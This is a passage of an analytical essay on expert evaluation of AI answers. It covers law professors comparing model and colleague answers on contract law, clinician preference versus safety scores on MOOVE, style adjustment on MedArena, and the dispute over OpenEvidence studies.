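Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The instructions asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible. By contrast, GDPval's human deliverables had gone through at least three rounds of review. The professors' answers probably resemble what a student hears in office hours, but they are not the best that a contracts professor can write.

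Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but could look up passages in the casebook. Both systems are now well behind the best models available.

Finally, the professors judged pairs of unlabelled answers, which appeared side by side in random order and never included their own. For each pair, they had to choose the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. The instructions mentioned clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but asked the professors to follow their overall judgement. Professors could also flag either answer, or both, as poor enough to hinder learning. The professors made 2,918 comparisons, and a comparison took 45 seconds on average in trial runs. Some comparisons were between Gemini and NotebookLM, and none were between two professors,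 although the paper's abstract describes all of them as comparisons between human and model answers.

Of the 16 professors, 15 had tenure, and they had held it for a median of 16 years. The paper does not report how long the professors had taught contracts or practised law, but professors normally teach for several years before getting tenure, so many had probably taught for about two decades. Six of the 16 (38%) worked at law schools ranked in the top 14. The team had invited all 60 professors who had recently used the casebook, and 22% of those worked at such schools.

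All sixteen are also co-authors of the paper. Three wrote the casebook, and Salinas and colleagues credit one of those three with helping to conceive the study. The blinding hid who wrote each answer, but the instructions told the professors that the study would test whether they preferred their colleagues' answers to those of models.

### How often the models won

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors' answers and NotebookLM won 74.75%, an average of 75.33%. All sixteen judges chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues' answers, and the judge least favourable to the models chose theirs 56% of the time. The type of question made little difference. Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on questions about cases or codes.

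The professors differed from each other much more. The most successful won 51.15% of comparisons with the two models, and the least successful won 2.96%. One professor did slightly better than Gemini, though the difference was not statistically significant, and one tied with NotebookLM. Each professor's figure is based on about ten answers, so it measures how well the professor did on a few quick replies.

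The harmfulness rate was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, whose individual rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of judges who flagged each answer, then averaged those shares over all the answers. A rate of 12% could therefore mean that every judge flagged the same 12% of answers, or that 12% of judges flagged each answer. The rate leaves out any errors the judges missed, although contracts professors should be good at spotting mistakes in first-year law.

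Like GDPval's graders, some professors may have recognised model answers despite the blinding. This problem did not arise in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), where lawyers rated only model answers. It matters here because lawyers can be prejudiced against machine-written work. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) reports that lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human work as more correct than those labelled as AI work. If the professors shared this prejudice and recognised some model answers, 75% understates how much they liked the content. But professors who volunteer for a study of AI may instead be biased in its favour.

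### A shared standard or a shared taste for model prose

The professors might have been applying a common professional standard, or they might all just like the way models write. To find out, the team measured how often judges agreed when at least two of them had seen the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two judges who each chose Gemini at random 75% of the time would agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Only agreement above that level would show that judges tend to favour the professor on the same pairs.

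The paper uses a lower threshold. If p is the share of a pair's judges who chose Gemini, its supplement defines the minimum agreement as:

minimum = |1 − 2p|

When p is 75%, this gives 50% instead of 62.5%. Observed agreement can never fall below this minimum, whatever the judges do. Salinas and colleagues wrongly describe it as the agreement to expect from judges who share a preference for the model but otherwise follow their private tastes. The study averaged about four votes per pair, and with four judges there are three possible results.

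| Votes | Observed agreement | Paper's minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 2 | 33% | 0% |

Agreement exceeds the minimum only when the vote is tied, which is when the judges disagree most. With two or three judges, agreement always equals the minimum. Four judges tossing coins would also score above the minimum on average, so a score above it is not evidence that the judges share a standard.

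It is better to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the judges chose independently, given Gemini's win rate on each type of question. The paper reports that rate for the types where Gemini did best and worst, and the rates for the other two types must lie between them.

| Type of question | Observed agreement | Expected from independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | about 77% | 62% to 65% |
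| Case or code | about 68% | 65% |
| Hypothetical | about 65% | 62% |
| Doctrine | about 65% | 62% to 65% |

Judges agreed well above the expected level only on policy questions. Kappa would be between 0.35 and 0.40 for these questions and about 0.1 or less for the other types. These estimates are rough, because the win rates also cover pairs that only one judge saw, and each type has only ten questions. The policy result is still interesting because these questions seldom have a single right answer. Gemini did not win unusually often on them, so the higher agreement suggests that judges recognised the same professors' answers as better than Gemini's.

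The spread in the professors' win rates is stronger evidence that the judges had something in common. If they shared only a taste for model prose, every professor should have won about 25% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons each, chance would rarely move a professor's win rate below 16% or above 34%, but the actual rates ran from 3% to 51%. The team also found that a judge was more likely to choose a professor's answer if the other judges had favoured it. This was true whether or not the judge's own answers had done well, although sixteen judges are too few to rule out a modest difference between those whose answers did well and those whose answers did not.

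However, the judges could agree without sharing a professional standard. If they all preferred longer answers, a professor who wrote two-line replies would lose with every judge. The team left comparisons between Gemini and NotebookLM out of its test, but these would have made a cleaner one, because a general preference for model prose wouldn't favour either model. Gemini won about 60% of these comparisons, so independent judges would agree about 52% of the time.

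Another approach is to add lay raters. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had postgraduate training in writing with 516 general readers. The trained readers agreed with each other more about writing quality (kappa = 0.41) than the general readers did (kappa = 0.08). A similar gap between law professors and people without legal training would suggest that the professors' standard comes from their profession.

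### Length and other surface features

The team also tested whether the way answers were written could explain the votes. Without considering meaning, they measured seven features of each answer: length, structure, nuance, legal references, confidence, readability and "pedagogical support", which covers question marks and phrases that guide the student. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted each vote from how the two answers differed on these features.

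Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.634 on the log-odds scale. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 65% of the time. Judges were less likely to choose answers that were easier to read (−0.262) or offered more pedagogical support (−0.371). The other four features had no clear effect.

The team sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the model win rate that these features predicted. The models generally won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted win rate. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the seven features explain only part of the preference, and that content probably explains some of the rest.

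However, the rest could also include aspects of style the team did not measure. Word counts do not distinguish a polished sentence from a clumsy one, and the professors had only three minutes to write. It would help to separate style from content if a model polished the professors' answers without changing the law in them and the comparisons were then repeated.

The team tried to keep the answers similar in length by telling the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90. This range covered the middle half of the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions, so about a quarter of those samples had fewer than 50 words. If the professors' answers in the study had similar lengths, many comparisons paired a very short human answer with a much longer model answer. The statistical model can adjust for this difference, but the adjustment can't establish how length itself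 affects judgements. Yang and colleagues could test that effect in JudgmentBench by deliberately reversing the lengths.

### Checking the model judge

The professors had time to judge only two systems, so the team used Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, to rank others. They first checked how well it agreed with the professors. For each professor, they found the majority choice of the other professors on each pair of answers, then counted how often that professor and Maverick each matched it. They dropped pairs on which the other professors had tied or nobody else had voted, an average of about 14% of each professor's pairs. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the best-matching professor, and more often than most.

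Using the same pairs for both makes the comparison fair, but a judge could pass this test without understanding contract law. Suppose three other judges each choose the model at random 75% of the time. Their majority favours the model in 84% of cases. A professor who also chooses the model at random 75% of the time matches that majority in 67% of cases, while a program that always chooses the model matches it in 84%. Maverick could therefore have outdone most professors on these pairs just by choosing whichever answer read like a model's. That strategy would not help when both answers came from models, but the team reports no separate result for those pairs.

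Maverick then judged 42,652 comparisons, most of them between models. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the professors last. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team suggests this may be because Google had stopped tuning its models specifically for education, but Maverick may also judge answers differently from the professors. The check covered only answers from Google's systems, so it doesn't show whether professors would agree with Maverick about Claude or ChatGPT. In the Bengali study, a model judge rated Gemini 2.0 Flash above OpenAI's 4.1 mini, while lawyers rated 4.1 mini higher.

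Maverick ranked NotebookLM and a commercial tutor well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both ran on that model and had access to the casebook. The professors also preferred plain Gemini to NotebookLM. The team suggests that Gemini may already have been able to answer questions on first-year contract law without the casebook, and that searching a long book may have added distracting material.

### Good answers and student learning

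The study tested single answers of up to about 155 words, whereas a professor in office hours can also ask what the student has misunderstood and adjust the explanation. The questions were also more settled than the paper's emphasis on legal judgement suggests. Professors labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, and only ten as depending on a vague standard or lacking a clear rule.

No students took part in the study, and the researchers did not measure learning. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how to use AI tools to improve learning is "still an open question".

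One reason to be cautious about the votes is that judges tended to prefer answers that were harder to read and contained fewer questions and less guidance. A professor who already knows the law may find such an answer efficient, but a first-year student might learn more from a simpler one that prompts thought. Wally Boston, an education blogger, points out in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* that a professor might deliberately withhold a neat answer to make a student reason. He also worries that models that reliably give the profession's standard view could make teaching more uniform.

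Salinas and colleagues recommend randomised trials within courses. One such trial could give some students the answers that professors preferred and others the answers they rejected, then test both groups on new hypotheticals.

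## MOOVE, where clinicians' preferences and safety scores came apart

The law professors could both vote on an answer and flag it as harmful, but they judged only two Google systems on first-year contract law. Clinicians have made far more judgements on MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a website where they both compare and score models' answers to medical questions. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, argue from the MOOVE data that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which models are safe.

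### Votes and scores on the same answers

Clinicians on MOOVE write medical questions, including short hypothetical patient cases that often contain a trap. They see two models' answers in random order, without the models' names, and pick the better one. They also score each answer on a list of criteria.

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| +2 | Strong |
| +1 | Generally good, with minor issues |
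| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts |
| −1 | Notable issues: could mislead, or omits key constraints |
| −2 | Severe failure: dangerous or materially misleading |

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is the main analysis. The criteria it names are harmlessness, accuracy, clinical reasoning, handling of uncertainty, seeking missing context, awareness of context, confidence, clarity, completeness, fairness and following instructions. It treats harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts, in line with current guidelines) as the main tests of safety, and counts any score of −1 or −2 as a failure. An answer that "could mislead" therefore counts the same as a dangerous one, and the paper gives no separate rate for −2.

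The data consist of 26,804 comparisons and about 377,000 scores, covering 13 models and 9,236 questions. An earlier workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, had 18,685 comparisons. Both versions report about 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, so the number of comparisons grew by 43% with almost no change in the size of the panel.

The raters come from 76 specialties, but the paper does not report their years of practice. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory, describes them as unpaid volunteers. CHUV, Lausanne's university hospital, reports that 241 of its clinicians contributed over 12,500 evaluations to its own MOOVE project. If those evaluations are part of the same data, the panel is less international than the number of countries suggests.

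### How often clinicians preferred the safer answer

Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, including the same clinician's vote and scores for both answers. They report how often the preferred answer scored worse than the rejected one, and how often it scored no better. From these figures, subtraction gives how often it scored the same and how often it scored better.

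| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the one they had scored as safer 93% of the time (54.0 of the 58.0% of votes where the scores differed). For accuracy the figure is 97%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of votes the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other, but nearly all of those were ties, where the two scores were equal and the clinician had to choose on other grounds.

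The votes may look better than they are because the same clinician gives both the vote and the scores. A clinician who likes an answer overall may score it generously on everything, which is the halo effect again. If one clinician voted and another scored the same pair, this problem would disappear, but some of the extra contradictions between votes and scores would then come from ordinary disagreement between clinicians.

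The paper doesn't report how many of the preferred answers had a failing score, the figure someone choosing a model would most want. Two answers that both score −2 tie on harmlessness, but one of them still wins the vote. The paper reports failure rates only for each model's answers overall, whether they won or lost.

### Two rankings of the same models

Twelve of the 13 models appear in the paper's main table, all of them well behind the best models now available. The preference scores come from a Bradley-Terry model. The last column shows which models also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

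| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
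| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

GPT-OSS, the clinicians' favourite, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Llama 3.3 came second to last in preference but had the second-lowest rate. Ranking the models by preference and by harmlessness failures gives two orders with a correlation of about 0.06, which is practically none, and for accuracy failures it is 0.08. (A chart in the paper reports −0.64 for harmlessness, which doesn't match the table.)

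The top two rows best support the paper's argument. A gap of 0.09 in preference score means clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52% of the time, so they were almost indifferent. Yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as Gemini, a difference that a hospital choosing between them by preference would miss.

However, Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models did not answer the same questions. This could make the preference and safety rankings differ even if every clinician voted on safety alone. Hard questions lower a model's safety scores but don't necessarily lower its win rate, because its opponent gets the same question. The five models that interpreted ECGs failed on accuracy 26% to 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 18% for the other seven.

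The results are still mixed when similar models are compared. Among the five models with ECG images, the ones clinicians preferred tended to fail less on accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Among the other seven, the preferred models tended to fail more (about −0.7), but the correlation shrinks to −0.2 without the two Llama models. Those two have perfect accuracy records, which must come from very few scores, since the margin of error for Llama 3.3's average reaches 2.32 on a scale that stops at 2. In a fair test, every model would answer the same few hundred questions.

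### How a model can win most comparisons and still be dangerous

Preference and safety rankings can also differ on the same questions, even when nobody is biased. Suppose Models X and Y both answer 100 medical questions. Ninety are ordinary, and both models answer them safely. X explains things slightly better, so clinicians prefer X on 63 of these and Y on 27. On the other ten, only X recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient, and clinicians choose Y every time. Clinicians therefore prefer X overall, 63 to 37, although Y is safer.

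| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins on ordinary questions | 63 | 27 |
| Wins on dangerous questions | 0 | 10 |
| Win rate | 63% | 37% |
| Dangerous answers | 10% | 0% |
| Average harmlessness score | 1.6 | 2.0 |

X wins comfortably, although every clinician chose the safer answer whenever there was one. The win rate is misleading because it counts avoiding a fatal dose the same as writing a tidier paragraph about hay fever. On ordinary questions, X leads by 63 − 27 = 36 small improvements, but it also gives ten dangerous answers. Y is therefore the better choice if one dangerous answer matters more than 3.6 small improvements, which in medicine it surely does.

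The average harmlessness score also hides the problem, and only the failure rate shows it. If safe answers score +2 and dangerous ones −2, X averages (90 × 2 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.6, which looks like the score of a good model with minor flaws.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected ranking. They reverse a vote whenever the rejected answer scored higher than the preferred one on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley-Terry model. They report that this changes the order of the models considerably. It would change nothing in the example, because no clinician voted against their own scores. The correction fixes contradictory votes, which were rare on MOOVE, but still weights all votes equally.

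### Failures by specialty

Some fields had far more failures than others. In the table, "either" means that an answer failed on harmlessness, accuracy or both.

| Specialty | Either | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiology (ECG) | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
| Diagnostics | 34.6% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 52 |
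| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

An overall ranking hides these differences, which a heart clinic would need to know about. But the questions also differed between specialties. The ECG questions required models to interpret an image, while the median endocrinology question was 15 words long. In general surgery, none of the 41 answers failed, but that is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

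The exact failure rates also call for caution because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main table, the five image models have failure rates of 35% to 53% on ECGs, well below the 86.9% cited here. None of the twelve models failed on harmlessness more than 18.0% of the time, yet another table gives 22.0% for shorter cases and 36.9% for longer ones. The differences may come from how the team grouped or counted the scores. That could explain a gap of a few points between two models, but the contrast between ECGs and endocrinology is too large to be explained this way.

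### What the votes followed

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predicted the votes, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no better than guessing) towards 1.

- Length, clarity and completeness: 0.588
- Harmlessness and accuracy: 0.551
- Refusing to answer, or referring the patient to more urgent care: 0.0002
- All of these together: 0.731

They call the first group "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of the preference than safety does. The label is doubtful because completeness is hardly a matter of presentation. An answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete and may also be unsafe. The two groups also overlap heavily, with each predicting most of what the other does. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the figure by 0.18, and doing the reverse raises it by 0.14.

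The evidence on length is more worrying. Winning answers were generally longer than losing ones. Across models, preference correlated fairly well with accuracy for short answers (a rank correlation of 0.62) but hardly at all for long ones (0.01). Clinicians may find errors harder to spot in long answers, but the difference could also arise because difficult cases tend to produce long answers. To learn why clinicians voted as they did, researchers would have to ask them, as MedArena does.

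### Whether clinicians agree about safety

The argument treats the safety scores as the better measure, so their reliability matters. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues looked at 1,325 MOOVE comparisons that at least two clinicians had reviewed. The clinicians were unanimous on the better answer in 576 (43%), and agreement between two clinicians judging the same pair had a kappa of only 0.223.

Clinicians agreed least about which answer was safer, even on the 576 unanimous pairs. Kappa was 0.306 for safety, compared with 0.398 for appropriate confidence, 0.446 for clarity and completeness, 0.509 for clinical soundness and 0.615 for fit to the clinical context. This may be partly because both answers were often safe, which leaves little difference to judge and lowers kappa. Elhassan and colleagues, who measured agreement on the scores themselves, found moderate agreement on harmlessness and less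 on accuracy. Clinicians may find it easier to agree that an answer is safe than on which of two is safer.

A separate study, *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that agreement between raters depends on how much of an answer they judge at once. The team used the freelance site Upwork to hire six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care, paying them $25 an hour. They judged 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. A third of the answers were written by physicians, a third by GPT-4 and a third by Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. The last column has two figures because the team combined the sentence ratings in two ways.

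| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers (kappa) | Agreement sentence by sentence (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend judging correctness sentence by sentence and relevance on the whole answer. This makes sense because a rater can check one fact on its own but needs the full answer to tell whether it addresses the question. Judging up to six sentences took nearly twice as long as judging the whole answer (460 seconds against 239), but judging three gave similar results in about the same time as a whole-answer rating.

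The score of 0.90 for correctness is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it is a Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would use every option equally often. The physicians rated about 97% of sentences correct. Two people who marked 97% of sentences correct at random would agree on about 94% of them, and the physicians' actual agreement was between 92% and 95%. The answers contained too few errors for the study to show whether physicians would agree on which sentences were wrong.

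The result for risks is the most relevant to MOOVE. When physicians rated a few whole answers a second time, they gave the same verdict on correctness 97% of the time, but on whether the answer communicated risks only 47% of the time. These figures are rough because each physician re-rated only six answers. Bologna and colleagues suggest that risk communication is hard to rate because raters have to think about what an answer should have mentioned. MOOVE's clinicians face the same difficulty, since an answer can score −1 for omitting a key constraint.

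Length may affect safety scores as well as votes. Physicians' answers in the Upwork study were the shortest, and their correctness rating was 0.78 out of 1 when raters judged whole answers but 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked short answers down for being short. The answers may also have left out needed information, which raters could penalize only when judging whole answers.

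### Comparing answers on safety alone

One remedy would be to keep the comparison but ask clinicians only which answer is safer. In the example of X and Y, this would produce 90 ties and ten wins for Y. Y's win rate would be 55% if ties count as half a win and 100% if they are dropped. In principle, clinicians would also no longer reward X for its clearer writing.

But a tie button would not reveal how safe either model is. If a third model made the same ten dangerous recommendations as X, the two would tie on all 100 questions, just as two safe models would. Clinicians would still have to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which is the judgement on which Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found the least agreement.

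Counting failures directly is better, but it requires many answers. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Counting also assumes that clinicians recognise a dangerous answer when they read it, which researchers could test by planting errors.

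## Clinicians judging answers to real clinical questions

Many of MOOVE's questions were invented cases with a trap in them, whereas clinicians on MedArena ask their own questions. They then choose between two models' answers without being told what to look for. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians, most with at least five years of licensed practice, cast 1,571 votes on twelve models, all of which are now far behind the best available.

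About a third of the questions asked for medical facts, which exam-style tests also cover. Another third were about treatment, such as which oral antibiotics to give a pneumonia patient who is going home, and about a fifth described a case to diagnose. Clinicians also asked for help with paperwork, including a letter appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug.

Wu and colleagues modelled MedArena on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote and most people do so within seconds. Clinicians on MedArena took 2.5 minutes on average to vote, but the median was only 55 seconds. A typical pair of answers is about 8,000 characters long and would take about five minutes to read in full. Most voters must therefore have skimmed the answers, unless they read much of the text while it was still appearing on the screen.

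### The reasons clinicians gave

Clinicians explained only 153 of their votes, and a small OpenAI model sorted the explanations into types. About a third praised depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some of the comments on accuracy were very specific. One clinician pointed out that a model had described a cell structure that was not in the image. About a tenth concerned references, including one complaint that a cited source did not exist. (The paper's abstract ranks clarity above accuracy, but its results section puts accuracy second.)

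Clinicians may still care more about accuracy than about detail, since accuracy can't decide the vote when both answers are correct. Their reasons for voting also depended on the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for questions about documentation, while presentation and clarity made up 60% for questions about communication with patients. Both percentages must come from small numbers of votes, since there were only 153 reasons in total.

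Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads the published table with a win rate of 58%. The ten win rates in the table average 38%, but they would average about 50% if each tie counted as half a win, so Wu and colleagues probably counted only outright wins. They don't report how often clinicians chose "neither", which would have shown how often neither answer was usable.

### Taking style out of the ranking

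To find out whether formatting had influenced the ranking, Wu and colleagues added five style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. In the ordinary version, the log-odds that Model A beats Model B equal the difference between their strengths, a − b. The extended version is:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅

Each d measures how much the two answers differ on one feature. For length, it is the difference divided by the total, so answers of 6,000 and 4,000 characters give 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2. The team then rescaled each d so that one unit is a standard deviation. Each w is a weight for how strongly that feature influences the votes, and the team estimated the weights and the models' strengths together. The last column below converts each weight into a model's win rate against an equally strong model when it has one standard deviation more of the feature.

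| Feature | Weight | 95% interval | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |

Bold text helped an answer, while lists hurt it. These opposite estimates are a little suspicious, because answers with many lists usually contain a lot of bold text too, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

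Adjusting for style changed the top of the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first, and GPT-4o moved up to second. The published ratings leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-4o ranks first there, with 1,110 points to Flash Thinking's 1,093. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of roughly 35 to 55 points, so the order is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, 50 points, but stayed second to last. The ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96.

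In a simple test, preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the weight of length in the full model is close to zero.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Model M typically writes 4,500 characters and Model N writes 3,500. Clinicians prefer M in 70 of 100 comparisons because it is more accurate, and none of them cares about length. The winners are 70 long answers and 30 short ones, averaging 4,200 characters, while the losers average 3,800. In the simple test, longer answers therefore appear to have an advantage. The full model already accounts for M's 70% win rate by rating M as stronger, so length would get a positive weight only if M won even more often when its answer was unusually long. It doesn't, so length gets a weight of zero. The apparent effect of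 length can also disappear when the full model includes another style term, for example if long answers win because they contain more bold text.

Wu and colleagues conclude that an answer's length has little effect on how clinicians judge its quality. The interval is too wide to be sure, since its upper end corresponds to a 58% win rate for the longer answer. If a model's answers are always long, it is also hard to tell from the votes whether clinicians prefer them for their length or their quality. Subtracting the effect of style can be unfair, because bold text that helps a doctor find the dose makes an answer more useful.

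### Two studies of OpenEvidence

MedArena left out specialised medical tools such as OpenEvidence because they offered no API, which would have let its software send them questions automatically. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. It is free for individual doctors and makes money from advertising.

In June 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and his colleagues found in *Nature Medicine* that general models did better than OpenEvidence. Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence.

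| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran it | NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin | Academics from several American universities; OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the raters |
| Real questions | 100 that NYU physicians had put to an internal version of GPT | 620 that physicians had put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 clinicians, three per answer | 149 physicians, matched to the question's specialty |
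| Method | Scored each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Compared two answers, on a five-point scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Result | General models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead on every criterion |

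The NYU team also tested UpToDate Expert AI, a rival clinical tool, and used two public tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. HealthBench, created by OpenAI, is a set of health conversations with scoring rubrics. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

| | MedQA | HealthBench |
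| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the 100 real questions, the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries above Google's search results, and the three general models did better. iatroX, a competitor of OpenEvidence, writes in its blog post *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* that OpenEvidence fell short more in clarity than in knowledge.

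Feng and colleagues measured results by win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate is 50 plus half the win difference. OpenEvidence's win difference of 24.7 points for accuracy therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 62%.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
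| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

These figures come from the physicians who saw the answers without the list of citations, which the team hid because it could reveal which system had written an answer. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality, which these physicians had to judge from any guidelines or studies mentioned in the text. Among the 49 physicians who saw the citations, this lead was larger, at 59.3 points.

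Agreement between raters was modest. Two physicians judging the same pair agreed about 75% of the time, but the team counted verdicts one step apart as agreement, such as "about equal" and "somewhat better" for either answer. Under that rule, two people choosing at random among the five options would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability.

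### The objections and the replies

OpenEvidence attacked the NYU study on LinkedIn and X. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company also sent *Nature Medicine* a letter calling for a retraction and a public apology.

OpenEvidence mainly objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have seen the answers in training. The NYU researchers had acknowledged this limitation, and it does not apply to the 100 real questions, which were unpublished. OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style, citing a case where its tool scored 20% lower for leaving out an email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, added that models do the scoring and tend to favour answers from related models.

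The company then pointed out that the real questions were added only after peer reviewers criticised the two public tests. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, checked the review record and confirmed this. But it is hardly an argument against the real questions, since peer review should lead researchers to add better evidence. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the real questions the most convincing part of the study.

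OpenEvidence's stronger objection was that NYU had not explained how it chose the 100 questions. UpToDate likewise objected that others could not reproduce the sample. NYU had published its rubric and some example questions, but not the full set.

The most serious accusation was an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the authors had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by the results. Spichak notes that the authors submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it was published. That makes hasty retaliation less likely, but without the date of the refusal it doesn't settle the matter.

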